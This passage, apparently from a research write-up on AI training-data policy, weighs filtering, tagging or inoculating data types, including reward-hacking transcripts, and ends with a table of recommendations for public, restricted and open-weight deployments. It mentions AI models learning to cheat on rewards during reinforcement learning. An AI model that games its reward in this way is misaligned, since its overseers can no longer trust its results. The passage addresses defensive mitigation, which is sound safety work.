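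The choice is harder for **reward-hacking transcripts**. They mostly teach a tendency, so leaving them out may give little protection against later fine-tuning. Rathi and Radford suggest their filtering results could extend to misaligned behaviour, but did not test this. A model can also discover such cheating on its own during reinforcement learning. But leaving the transcripts out avoids tying the behaviour to a prompt that users might restore. If the transcripts contain useful skills that the developer can't get elsewhere, an inoculation adapter is a better candidate for an open model than an inoculation prompt, because the developer can keep the adapter private.

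The entries in this table are judgements based on separate experiments, most of them on small models.

| Type of data | Hosted service for the public | Hosted service for approved users | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor writing | Tag it | Tag it | Tag it, but check the "low" mode for insecure code |
| Toxic language | Keep some and steer away from it, or tag it and control the tag on the server | The same, with the toxic mode available for work such as moderation research | Filter it for a less toxic default, but expect little resistance to retraining |
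| Dangerous knowledge | Filter it, or turn off the module that holds it | Turn on only the modules that the user needs | Filter it, or delete the module before release |
| Reward-hacking transcripts | Leave them out, or inoculate and then train the model to ignore the restored prompt | Use a separate model for research on cheating | Leave them out, or use an inoculation adapter and keep it private |
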